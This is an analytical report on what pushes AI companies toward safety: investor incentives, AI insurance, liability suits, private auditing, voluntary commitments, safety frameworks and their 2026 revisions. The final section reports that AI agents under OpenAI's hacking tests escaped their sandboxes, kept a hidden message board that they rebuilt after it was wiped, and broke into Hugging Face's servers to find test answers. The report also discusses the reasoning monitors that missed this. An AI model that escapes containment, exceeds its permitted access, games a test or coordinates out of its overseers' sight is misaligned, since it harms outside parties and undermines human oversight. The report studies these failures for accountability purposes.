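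Wang and Soni's *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (2026) recounts a report that an OpenAI model had breached Australia's health-system database. In October, OpenAI was telling investors that growth had accelerated since the launch of GPT-6 Astra, according to a source cited in The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). The new model may have been good enough to outweigh any worries about the breach, so this is only weak evidence that customers ignore incidents, but it does count against the idea that incidents reliably drive them away.

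Anthropic told investors that new models drive its customers' usage, and that staying at the frontier inherently involves a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases. A few customers are large enough to demand things other than new models. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026) reports that two of them supplied nearly a quarter of its 2025 revenue without long-term contracts. Governments also have a reason to demand protection for people other than the buyer, because they answer to voters. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that public buyers require safety audits, with the strictest requirements in fields such as health and defence.

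### Investors

Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. In its S-1, the document that American companies file before selling shares to the public, it warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Risks took up 93 of the 335 pages, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, used 38 pages to describe risks for its own listing. Investors bought Anthropic's shares anyway. Orders reportedly came to six times the shares available, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. Anthropic priced the shares at $83, above its planned range of $70 to $78, and they opened at $111.50, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026). They closed that day at about $97.

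The length of a risk section is a poor measure of how seriously a company takes safety, because shareholders can sue over a danger the company failed to mention. Anthropic's statements about money are more informative. In a September draft that Wang and Soni describe, it called safety work "resource-intensive" and said the returns were unclear, but also said it believed "the market will reward" reliable and secure AI. The draft gave no figure for safety spending, although Anthropic had said separately that safety work used about 6 percent of its research computing power in a sample week in July. If Anthropic were confident of the reward, it would have good reason to show investors how much it was spending on safety.

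Thezvi reads Anthropic's S-1 as playing down both the danger and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. In his reading, Anthropic won't slow down unless the rest of the industry does, and it claims it will lose to rivals unless it uses its own AI to build better AI.

Before Anthropic's listing, mostly financial news moved its expected valuation. The Paypers reports that prospective buyers estimated up to $2 trillion in early October, then $1.4 trillion to $1.5 trillion after the company briefed them on its finances. Talks moved to between $1.2 trillion and $1.3 trillion after the Nasdaq 100 fell 6.4 percent on 5 November. This doesn't prove that investors ignored safety, since they already knew about the danger and may have allowed for it in their estimates. However, they have no financial reason to allow for extinction because, as thezvi points out, Anthropic's shares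 and bonds would perform identically if the company killed everyone.

Investors do have reason to worry about failures that interrupt the business, because delays to a model release or a stock market listing cost them money. Trevor Noren of Sage Road Research told the Los Angeles Times that the more immediate concern was how "model misbehavior" would affect AI companies' ability to grow. OpenAI had just held back a model that did poorly in safety evaluations, and Altman had signalled that safety risks would delay the company's listing.

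The same costs create pressure to release models quickly. The Tech Portal puts Anthropic's purchase and lease commitments at about $895 billion, with $69.8 billion due within a year. Anthropic's revenue depends on usage while many of its costs are fixed, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, so a long pause could quickly become expensive.

The innovation-led case also assumes that a careless firm damages its own reputation, but the damage may spread to its rivals. Anthropic warned investors that a serious incident at any frontier developer could bring "broad reputational damage to the AI industry" and sweeping regulation, as Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports. If so, a careful firm suffers for its rivals' mistakes and shares the benefit of its own care with them. Reputation then gives companies a reason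 to want common rules, but gives each company less reason to spend more on safety than the others.

Public shareholders who wanted more safety could not force Anthropic to provide it. The seven co-founders control 50.1 percent of the vote through a single share, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the seven directors. The same arrangement protects the company from shareholders who want it to spend less on safety, so its restraint depends largely on the founders and the trust.

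### Insurers

Insurers have a more direct reason to care about safety because they pay when something goes wrong. They can charge careless clients more, refuse the worst of them and make precautions a condition of cover. Tomei and colleagues give the example of commercial property, where rising premiums led owners to install new roofs. Firms with poor security may also pay more for cyber insurance or fail to get it.

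Insurers have begun to sell AI policies on these lines. Armilla AI (2026), which sells insurance backed by the Lloyd's market in London, announced cover of up to $25 million per organisation, including for false outputs, mistakes by AI agents and damage to other people's property. Each policy comes with an independent certification of the client's AI system. National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks* reports that another insurer, Cowbell, will cover small and medium-sized businesses from January 2027 when their AI agents exceed their authority or act without required approval.

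Policy terms can remove much of this protection. Bloomberg Law describes some policies that cover only a "declared and scheduled" model used for its declared purpose, and others that exclude "black-box" systems the client can't explain. Anthropic concedes that developers can't fully control any given model output, so a strict reading of the black-box exclusion could rule out most modern AI.

Insurers have been preparing to remove AI from their ordinary policies. In July 2025 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard wording for the American market, published optional exclusions for generative AI. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reports 4,078 state-level records of insurers filing such exclusions by the end of July 2026, with 2,369 already in force, based on a count by Trades Coverage, which sells insurance to contractors. Under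 the broadest wording, a builder who used AI for a single cost estimate could lose cover for a later claim connected with it.

A filing lets an insurer exclude AI but doesn't show that it has. AIG, W. R. Berkley and Great American have all sought permission to exclude AI, but AIG told regulators that it had "no plans to implement" its exclusions immediately, according to aicentral's *The coverage gap*. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, expects insurers to adopt some form of exclusion rapidly, though she says some may charge extra for the risk instead (Jergler 2026, *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*). Many traditional policies still cover AI losses, according to Jones Day's *“A-Eye” On Coverage* (2026). Insurers treated cyber risk similarly, first excluding it from general policies and then building a separate market for it, which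 is an encouraging precedent for ordinary AI failures.

A failure that hits every client at once is much harder to insure than separate failures. Suppose an insurer has 10,000 clients, each with a 1 percent chance of a $1 million loss in a year. If the losses are independent, the insurer can expect about 100 claims costing $100 million, and will rarely see more than 120. A premium of $12,000 per client would bring in $120 million, enough for nearly every year. But suppose all the clients use the same model, and the 1 percent is the chance that this model fails for everyone. The average annual loss is still $100 million, but the insurer pays nothing in most years and $10 billion in a bad one, which is more than 80 years of premiums.

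Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a $400 million or $500 million loss at one company, but he worried about "systemic, correlated, aggregated risk", according to aicentral. Anthropic warned in its S-1 that losses from a catastrophe could exceed the capacity of any single insurer and "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate".

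A cap on cover also limits an insurer's incentive to prevent very large losses. An insurer that owes at most $25 million has no more financial interest in preventing a $25 billion loss than in preventing an equally likely $25 million one. The current market therefore gives insurers good reason to inspect a company's AI customer-service agent, but much less reason to find out whether a frontier model could help someone start an epidemic.

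### Courts

A person harmed by AI can usually try to sue for negligence or product liability. A negligence claim requires proof that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and so caused the harm. A product liability claim depends on whether the product was defective, and in its strict form it doesn't require proof of carelessness.

Walters v. OpenAI shows how hard negligence can be to prove. ChatGPT had falsely accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzlement, and he sued for defamation. In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI, partly because Walters had not shown that the company had been less careful than a reasonable developer. Courts often look to industry practice when they decide what is reasonable, so a developer may be safe from a negligence claim if its competitors are just as lax.

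Product liability looked more promising for victims in Megan Garcia's case against the chatbot company Character.AI, which she sued in 2024 after her 14-year-old son's suicide. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims proceed and treated the app as a product to the extent that they concerned its design. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed that reasoning.

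A company that uses an AI system may also have to pay, even if another company built it. A Canadian tribunal made Air Canada honour a discount that its chatbot had invented. In a case about a developer's own service, the solar company Wolf River Electric is seeking more than $110 million from Google, whose AI search summaries falsely described a state lawsuit against Wolf River. The solar company says that customers cancelled contracts and that it lost $25 million in sales in 2024.

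These cases give some support to Thierer's and Cato's claim that existing law already applies to AI, but in each the harm was easy to trace. If a criminal used one of several similar models to plan an attack, the victims would have to prove which model the criminal had used, that it had made a difference, and that the developer was responsible even though the criminal chose to attack. Even a victim who could prove all this would need a defendant with enough money to pay the damages.

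### When the damage exceeds the firm's worth

Liability doesn't fully deter a firm that is *judgment-proof*, meaning that it can't pay for all the damage it could cause. Dean Ball, an analyst at the Foundation for American Innovation, gives the example of a firm worth $800 billion that causes $5 trillion of damage. The firm could pay for at most 16 percent of that damage.

The shortfall affects the firm's decisions before any accident happens. If the disaster has a 1 percent chance of happening, the expected damage is $50 billion, but the firm expects to lose only $8 billion. It would therefore refuse to spend $10 billion on a precaution that removed the danger, even though the precaution would save society $50 billion in expected damage. Better courts wouldn't help, because the firm doesn't have the other $4.2 trillion.

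Anthropic's market value at the end of its first day of trading was about $1.3 trillion, counting only shares already issued. That is 26 percent of Ball's $5 trillion, but the value would collapse if the company had just caused such a disaster. Anthropic's $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September would cover less than 3 percent of the $5 trillion. Victims might also have to compete for that money with lenders and with the suppliers to whom Anthropic has promised hundreds of billions of dollars.

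One proposed remedy is to require developers to buy insurance before releasing a model, which would give insurers a reason to inspect them before an accident. Brundage and colleagues suggest a limited version, in which governments would buy frontier AI only from companies with explicit cover for AI risks. The main objection is that insurers lack the capacity to cover the largest losses. Requiring cover for $5 trillion of damage would amount to a ban, because nobody sells such cover. Requiring $500 million, the top of Kalinich's range, might be feasible but would cover only one ten-thousandth of that loss. The smaller requirement could still be worthwhile for the inspections it brings. If the government covered the rest, taxpayers would bear the risk, and officials would have to decide what to charge for it.

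Catastrophe bonds would raise money from investors instead. They pay high interest but lose their value if a specified disaster occurs. Tomei and colleagues expect that large AI incidents could lead to a market in these bonds. A law could require developers to issue them, so that the money would be available before any disaster. The interest rate would also give the public an estimate of the danger. If investors who could lose everything demanded 3 percentage points more than on a safe bond, they would be estimating the yearly chance of disaster at no more than about 3 percent.

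Catastrophe bonds often pay out after a simple measurable event, which may not match the losses people suffer. Tomei and colleagues cite the 2024 CrowdStrike incident, in which a faulty software update disabled computers around the world, as an example of this mismatch. Defining a trigger for a kind of AI disaster that has never happened would be even harder. Investors would also know less about the danger than the developer does, and their money would cover only a small part of a loss in the trillions.

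In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, argues that when a developer causes an accident that could have been a catastrophe, courts should award punitive damages for the catastrophic risk. Suppose a model causes $10 million of harm in an incident that had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $1 trillion. The expected value of the larger harm is $100 million, so the court would add that to the $10 million while the firm could still pay.

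This remedy directly addresses the judgment-proof problem, but a jury would have to estimate the probability of an event that didn't happen. In the example, the penalty is ten times the compensation, and the US Supreme Court has said that few penalties at or above that ratio will satisfy the Constitution. The remedy also comes too late if the first accident is the catastrophe.

### Private auditors

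Some of these problems could ease if outsiders knew how safe a developer was. Audits could provide this information, but someone has to be willing to pay for them. Armilla's clients already get an independent certification with their insurance. Brundage and colleagues want much broader audits that would also cover models a company uses only internally, its security against theft and how its managers make safety decisions. A customer would get only a small part of the benefit from such an audit and could leave others to pay for it.

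Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose that governments create demand for safety through *regulatory markets*. Elected officials decide what outcomes the public needs, and the government licenses private regulators to achieve them. AI companies must buy the services of one of these regulators, which compete to find cheaper and better methods and can lose their licences if they don't achieve the outcomes. The government doesn't have to write detailed technical rules, but it must be able to tell when a regulator is failing, which is difficult when the outcome to prevent is a disaster that may happen only once.

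In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Ball proposes voluntary certification of AI developers by private bodies that government authorises and oversees. Certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. A developer unsure how courts will treat it could find this protection very valuable.

His own example of the judgment-proof firm shows that this value is limited, however. With a 1 percent chance of a $5 trillion disaster, the protection would save the firm at most $8 billion in expected damages, while the expected harm to others is $50 billion. The firm would therefore spend far less on auditing to get the protection than the danger justifies. The protection would also cover smaller harms, whose victims the firm could have compensated in full. Ball could reply that lawsuits are a slow and erratic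 way to improve safety and that a good certifier would prevent more harm, but that depends on how good the certifiers are.

California has taken up parts of this approach in two laws signed in September 2026. SB 813 began in 2025 as a bill to let the attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI developers. The original bill gave certified developers a defence against claims for personal injury and property damage. Critics can reasonably object that a private certificate shouldn't decide whether an injured person gets compensation. But without a legal benefit or a duty to be certified, developers have little reason to seek certification except to reassure customers.

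As introduced, AB 1405 proposed a state register in which AI auditors would have to enrol, and a way for people to report misconduct. A register makes it easier to find out who is auditing and to notice repeated complaints, but it doesn't create demand for audits.

In most of these arrangements the developer pays the auditor, which can corrupt the result. Suppose a strict auditor would refuse a certificate to 30 percent of models and a lenient one to 5 percent, and that both certificates bring the same legal protection. A developer worried about its model has an incentive to hire the lenient one. The strict auditor then loses business until it relaxes its standards or closes. Frontier auditors are particularly exposed to this pressure because they have so few clients that losing one could cost an auditor a large part of its income. The White House accord also leaves signatories to hire their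 own auditors.

Brundage and colleagues propose requiring auditors to disclose their financial relationships, using standard contracts to stop developers from shopping around for a favourable auditor, and making staff who move between auditors and developers wait before starting the new job. They also want urgent work on ways to pay auditors that leave them less dependent on the companies they examine. Some of the paper's contributors work for organisations that test AI models, and so could gain from a larger market for audits, but these proposals would restrict auditors as well as developers.

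Independent auditors wouldn't be enough if the developer could hide things from them. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance, from audits that rely heavily on information from the company to audits that can rule out serious deception. Current practice reaches the first level at best. They recommend the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers, and say the third and fourth aren't yet technically or organisationally feasible. For now, therefore, a certificate would depend partly on the developer's honesty.

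They also recommend a body to audit the auditors, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the firms that audit American public companies. The government would give final approval to its standards, and it could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Illinois has gone further in creating demand for audits by legally requiring them. Both measures use private expertise, but they need public officials who can tell a good audit from a bad one.

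## How far companies keep their voluntary commitments

AI companies have made three rounds of joint safety promises to governments, in 2023, 2024 and 2026. Nobody can fine a company just for breaking one of these promises. Evidence about whether companies keep them comes mostly from what the companies publish and from a few researchers who have compared those publications with the promises.

### The three rounds

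The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) recounts a meeting in May 2023 between President Biden and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. Seven companies signed the first round of commitments that July, eight more signed in September, and Apple signed a year later. The main promises, out of eight, were to have insiders and outsiders test models for dangerous abilities, to share information about risks, to protect model weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which are all a thief needs to copy it), and to report publicly on what models can do and how they fail. Others covered labels for AI-generated content, research on bias and privacy, and work on problems such as climate change.

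These promises were narrower than they sounded. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that the July text applied only to models more powerful overall than any then on the market. It would not have covered a new model only as capable as GPT-4, OpenAI's best at the time. For the September group, the threshold was each company's own best model. The companies intended to keep the promises until regulations on the same issues came into force. Biden's executive order on AI has since been rescinded, but nobody has withdrawn the promises.

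Sixteen companies signed the second round of commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a *safety framework*, a policy stating which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it will do when it finds them. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below limits set in advance. This is the strongest promise in any of the three rounds, although each company chooses its own limits.

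The third is the White House accord of September 2026, which has four layers: internal controls on models, an internal team to check that the controls work, an external auditor, and an independent board committee to oversee the rest. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces the text, which ends with the statement that "each of our companies are committed to doing this". This is firmer than the wording in summaries, which often say that companies "should" do these things.

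| | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | Accord, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 16, counting Apple in 2024 | 20, counting later arrivals | 6 |
| Main promise | Test models, protect weights, report publicly | Publish a framework and stop if risks exceed its limits | Four layers of controls and audits |
| What the public gets to see | Reports on capabilities, limitations and safety tests | The framework | No required publication |
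| Penalty for breaking it | None | None | None |

The accord covers fewer subjects than the 2023 promises but reaches further into how a company is run. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* singles out the board committee because a company can have strong financial reasons to release a model even when its tests have found unresolved risks. Directors who receive the auditor's findings directly can't later claim they weren't told. However, the accord doesn't specify what the committee must do when an auditor reports a serious problem.

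The 2026 accord is a step back from the 2023 pledges on public disclosure. The 2023 signatories promised public reports on their safety tests, but a company can comply fully with the accord without publishing anything about its audits. The commitments have made little progress in three years on the choice of auditor. O'Brien and Miller noted in 2023 that the pledges didn't detail who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable, and the accord likewise sets no standards for an auditor's qualifications, independence or methods. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls this sort of gap a "giant loophole", though her own firm sells AI assurance and would benefit from stricter rules.

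Amazon and Microsoft, which both signed the July 2023 voluntary commitments, did not sign the accord, while Elon Musk's xAI did. The six signatories had no deadlines until they met the administration's AI task force on 3 December. They then agreed to hire auditors by the end of December and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. According to CNA, they "will aim to" have their board committees meet by the same date.

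These dates make the accord easier to check than the 2023 pledges were. By February, anyone will be able to ask each company for the name of its auditor and the date of its committee's first meeting. But the announced milestones don't include a date for a first audit report. Until an auditor reports, outsiders can check only that the companies have appointed auditors and set up committees.

### Broken promises as consumer deception

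The Cato Institute thinks the accord has more force than critics say. It argues that because the companies made their promises in public, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could punish a company that breaks them, which would give self-regulation an enforcer without any new law.

American law forbids deceptive business practices, and the FTC can treat a broken promise as deception if the promise was likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that mattered to their choices. Facebook, the best-known example, settled charges in 2012 that it had deceived users about their privacy, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that settlement.

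How well FTC enforcement would work for AI safety depends on which promise a company breaks. If a signatory announces that it has hired an external auditor when it has not, it has made a false statement of fact, and the FTC would have an easy case. If it instead hires a small consultancy that reads its policies for a week and approves them, it has arguably kept its word, because the accord sets no standard for auditors. The promise of "robust" internal controls is even vaguer, and Cato itself asks which agency or document would determine whether controls are robust.

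A hacking incident would be harder to judge than either. The signatories promised controls "to ensure that" their models do not hack other systems in unintended ways. If a model does so anyway, the FTC could argue that the company promised a result and failed to deliver it. The company would reply that it promised controls and had them, and that no control is perfect.

The FTC would also have to show that the promise mattered to customers. The signatories have made this easier with their public statements. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, for example, wrote that the accord should give people "more confidence" that the technology will work as intended, which the FTC could cite as evidence that the company wanted the public to rely on it. But the people most at risk from a stolen or misused model are mostly not the company's customers, and a remedy designed for misled customers may do little for them.

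The FTC's remedies are also slow. The agency generally can't fine a company for a first deception of this kind until it has obtained an order and the company has violated it. In Facebook's case, seven years passed between the settlement and the penalty. This process is tolerable for privacy, where the FTC can catch a company that repeats the offence, but it is poorly suited to a harm that may happen only once.

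Whether the FTC would bring such a case depends partly on politics. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is one of four officials leading the president's new Super Intelligence Force, which coordinates federal AI policy, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). He would be enforcing a promise that his own administration presents as an achievement. When Trump listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of the models, he named the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA but not the FTC, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. One omission in a press briefing is weak evidence, but nobody announced an enforcement mechanism either.

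Cato has the opposite worry, that an administration could punish a company it disliked with little justification, because the accord sets no limits on how the government may respond to a breach. A company doesn't know whether passing an audit would protect it from legal action, or whether the penalty would be a fine or something closer to a market ban, such as the export controls that Cato says the government used against Anthropic's models. An enforcer with this much discretion could be lenient with friends and harsh with enemies. A statute with defined duties and penalties would address both concerns, so this argument is an awkward one for an opponent of new rules to make.

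Another gap is companies that never signed, because the FTC cannot hold a new developer to a promise it didn't make. Cato suggests that courts might come to treat the accord as the industry's standard of care, which would bind those companies too. That would help people who sue for negligence, as Mark Walters did, because a developer without a competent auditor would look careless next to competitors that had one. Cato admits that courts would have to settle this case by case.

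The argument from publicity also fails where the promise is secret, because customers can't be misled by a commitment they have never been able to read. Under the executive order of June 2026, the government reviews frontier models before release under a voluntary framework that the administration had not published by September. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump to publish the framework.

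Antitrust law may discourage the accord's signatories from keeping their commitment to meet regularly and set common standards. Crowell & Moring warn that this could raise antitrust concerns, and plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to "pace" AI development.

### How the 2023 signatories scored

The most detailed check on the companies' commitments covers the first of the three rounds. Wang and colleagues used the wording of the eight promises of 2023 to break them into 30 yes-or-no items, and scored all 16 signatories on each. One item is whether the company has a programme to detect insider threats. A company earned the point if it had published enough to show that it met the item by the end of 2024. The researchers ignored leaks, journalism and outside analysis, so that each company controlled its own score by deciding what to publish.

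The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 percent, equivalent to 25 of the 30 items. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, scored lowest, with 13 percent, or four items. The top six companies, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, each scored at least 60 percent. All six belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety work. Membership probably raised their scores directly, since two of the items concern a forum for sharing information, but that can explain only a small part of their lead.

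The companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17 percent. Eleven of the 16, including Meta, Nvidia and IBM, scored zero because they disclosed nothing the researchers could credit. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some of these companies largely don't develop models and had few weights to protect. The other five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) must therefore have averaged a little over half, and as a group they disclosed a fair amount about security. Four of those five had attended Biden's meeting in May 2023, after which the White House held a session on cybersecurity at the companies' request.

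The scores reflect what companies disclosed, so a shortfall of 47 percent does not show that companies broke 47 percent of their promises. Only one of the eight promises, the one on public reporting, required them to publish anything. A company that protected its model weights perfectly but said nothing about it would get the same zero as a company that left them unprotected. Silence can even be sensible, because a detailed description of security measures is useful to attackers. Wang and colleagues recognise this but think that companies could reveal more without endangering security or profits, which is surely true of a company that has published nothing.

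The scores can also be too generous. One item, on whether a company advances AI safety research, is scored yes or no, so a modest programme earns the same credit as a huge one. A company could also publish an excellent policy and ignore it. According to a New York Times report recounted by Duball, OpenAI ignored staff concerns about the security of its models months before its agents hacked into the company Hugging Face. If the report is right, the company with the best disclosure score later had a serious gap between policy and practice, which the scoring method could not have detected because it counts only what a company says about itself.

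Even a perfect score wouldn't prove that the pledge had any effect. Google and OpenAI were already testing their models before July 2023 and had commercial reasons to continue. To learn what the pledge added, a researcher would have to know what each company would have done without it. As a modest remedy, Wang and colleagues suggest that signatories report after six months what they did to meet each promise and what they changed. The 2023 pledges contained no such requirement and no monitoring mechanism.

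They also recommend that promises be precise and fit the companies that make them. By these standards the accord improves on the 2023 text in some respects. Its six signatories all develop AI models, and its promise of a board committee is precise. But the word "robust" is no more precise than the 2023 language, and without published audits the public has even less information for judging whether companies keep their promises.

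### What the safety frameworks promise

The most concrete promise companies made in Seoul was to publish a safety framework. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, found that 12 of the 20 signatories had done so. That is a respectable rate for a promise with no penalty for breaking it, and the 12 include most of the best-known American developers. But a company can keep the promise by publishing a framework that commits it to very little, so the researchers, who work mainly at the non-profit SaferAI, examined what each framework commits the company to do.

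One study scored the safety frameworks of 12 AI companies against 65 weighted criteria based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent and Cohere lowest with 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. A company that matched the best practice any of the 12 had committed to on each criterion would score 54 percent, three times the median.

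| Part of the framework | Median score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Governance (who decides and who checks) | 20% | 75% |
| Treatment (safeguards) | 21% | 54% |
| Identification (finding the risks) | 16% | 47% |
| Analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |

The low scores are less damning than they look. Nuclear engineers have had decades to develop their methods, and Stelling and colleagues say low marks may be natural for such a young field. One of them, Siméon Campos, helped devise the standard they used, and a different standard would have produced different numbers. The comparison with the peer ceiling is more informative because it doesn't depend on what nuclear engineers do. If a competitor has already committed to a practice, a company can't easily claim that the practice is impossible.

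The gap is widest in governance, where companies can least blame a lack of new science. Any large company knows how to appoint a senior risk officer or use its internal auditors, yet the median score for having an executive in charge of risk was zero, and seven of the 12 frameworks scored zero for internal audit. Two of the four layers in the 2026 accord, an internal checking team and an independent board committee, would add governance that most of the frameworks lacked. If the signatories put both in place, their governance scores should rise considerably.

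A deeper problem is that most of the frameworks use phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions such as pausing development. Outsiders can check whether a company kept a promise to stop training when a model passes a certain test, until a named safeguard is working, but nothing the company does could break a promise that it "may consider" stopping. Companies also tend to promise to develop safeguards later instead of specifying them now. Stelling and colleagues accept that such flexibility can be pragmatic while the technology is uncertain, but conclude that the frameworks work better as tools for companies to improve their own methods than as a way for outsiders to hold them to account.

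A high rate of compliance could mean very little, because companies comply almost automatically with vague frameworks but sometimes fall short of demanding ones. Stelling and colleagues scored only the text of the frameworks and warn that it may not reflect what companies do. The AI Safety Index, published by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strict limits on AI, is broader, with 33 indicators in six areas of company conduct. No company got an overall grade better than C+ in the December 2025 edition. The wider scope is useful, but a grade that combines so many things is weak evidence of whether a company kept any particular promise.

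### When companies rewrite their promises

Companies can also change their frameworks, and Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had weakened over time without a clear justification. Because companies often don't list what they changed and why, outsiders can't easily tell a sensible update from a retreat from a commitment. Two revisions matter most because they concern what a company will do when caution becomes expensive.

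OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. The new version lets the company adjust its safety requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

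If a dangerous capability is already available from a careless competitor, withholding it may protect nobody and would lose OpenAI customers. Requiring a public announcement also helps, because it would show everyone that standards had slipped. But OpenAI judges the overall risk itself, when it has a strong commercial interest in the answer. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure risk relative to competitors, and warned that this could let the whole industry weaken its standards together. If every developer had the same clause, one careless release would entitle all of them to relax their standards, and each relaxation would then count as a change in the risks the others faced, without any company breaking its own framework.

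Anthropic made a bigger change in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. It dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that month in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In return, Anthropic promised to publish safety roadmaps and regular reports on the risks of its models. It argued that if a careful developer stopped while others went on, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the world could end up less safe.

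That argument fits economic models of a race, in which a company may break an unconditional promise to wait if moving first brings a large advantage. An honest conditional promise could be better than a bold one that everyone expects the company to abandon. Anthropic had also worked with its policy since 2023, and the new reports may give outsiders better information than the old pledge did. In these respects, the revision seems to reflect what the company had learned.

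Dropping the pause pledge also weakened Anthropic's commitments. By its own account, the company dropped it because rivals would not stop, rather than because it had found that a pause was unnecessary or that its safeguards were good enough. Supporters of binding oversight say voluntary promises can't withstand this pressure, and the company with the best-scoring framework gave way to it. The new policy is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's promise at Seoul, where signatories undertook not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they couldn't keep below their limits, with no exception for companies that are behind in a race. Anthropic could still comply with the letter of that promise by setting its limits high enough, since each signatory chooses its own.

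The old pledge also gave employees, journalists and customers a simple test, because Anthropic had to stop development if its safeguards were inadequate. Conditional promises largely lose this advantage. Under the new policy, people would first have to agree on whether Anthropic has a significant lead, and even those who follow the models closely can disagree about that. Counts of broken promises will also make voluntary practice look more reliable than it is unless they include promises that companies withdrew before keeping them became inconvenient.

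Laws that enforce a company's own framework give it a reason to follow that framework, but also a reason to promise less, because the most specific frameworks expose companies to the most penalties. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, although Stelling and colleagues say it remains legally unclear what counts as one. The FTC creates the same incentive to promise less whenever it punishes a broken promise. Under the European Union's code of practice for AI developers, by contrast, signatories' frameworks must meet specified criteria for managing risk, so a company can't reduce its exposure simply by writing a vaguer document.

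## What companies did in the incidents and pauses of 2026

In 2026, AI models under test at several frontier developers broke into outsiders' computer systems. Developers also interrupted training, and OpenAI shelved a model it had planned to release. These cases are evidence of what companies do when caution would hurt their business, which safety frameworks describe only as intentions. The important details in each case are who found the problem, how soon the company told anyone, what it gave up, and whether law or the press compelled it to act.

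### The attack on Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack, inside sandboxes that were supposed to have no internet access. AI agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for answers to the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the attack to a research model that the company didn't intend to release. The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data.

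On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it, and it reported the intrusion to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring picked up unusual activity on the company's internal systems. Investigators connected this activity with Hugging Face on 20 July. OpenAI admitted responsibility the next day, ten days after agents first ran code on Hugging Face's servers.

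Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board and noticed models reaching the internet when they shouldn't have. In early July, the agents' activity caused an outage, and the security team's repairs happened to wipe the board. The leaders who handled that incident didn't understand what the board was, so testing resumed, and by 8 July the agents had rebuilt the board.

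OpenAI also had monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, and it says the current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. Monitors of this kind already covered many training runs and most internal coding work, but not these evaluations. In later tests, the model's tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than 100-fold when OpenAI added the instructions and software that surround the model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's best protection was on the products that customers use. This is roughly what one would expect from market incentives, since no customer was paying for a safe internal test.

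The test was also partly to blame. It had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board during the attack. OpenAI now trains models to stop when a task is broken or impossible. Anthropic, after its own incidents, asked outside testers to confirm that every exercise can be solved. Both companies learned from failure in the way Thierer describes, and they could do so because the damage was small enough to repair.

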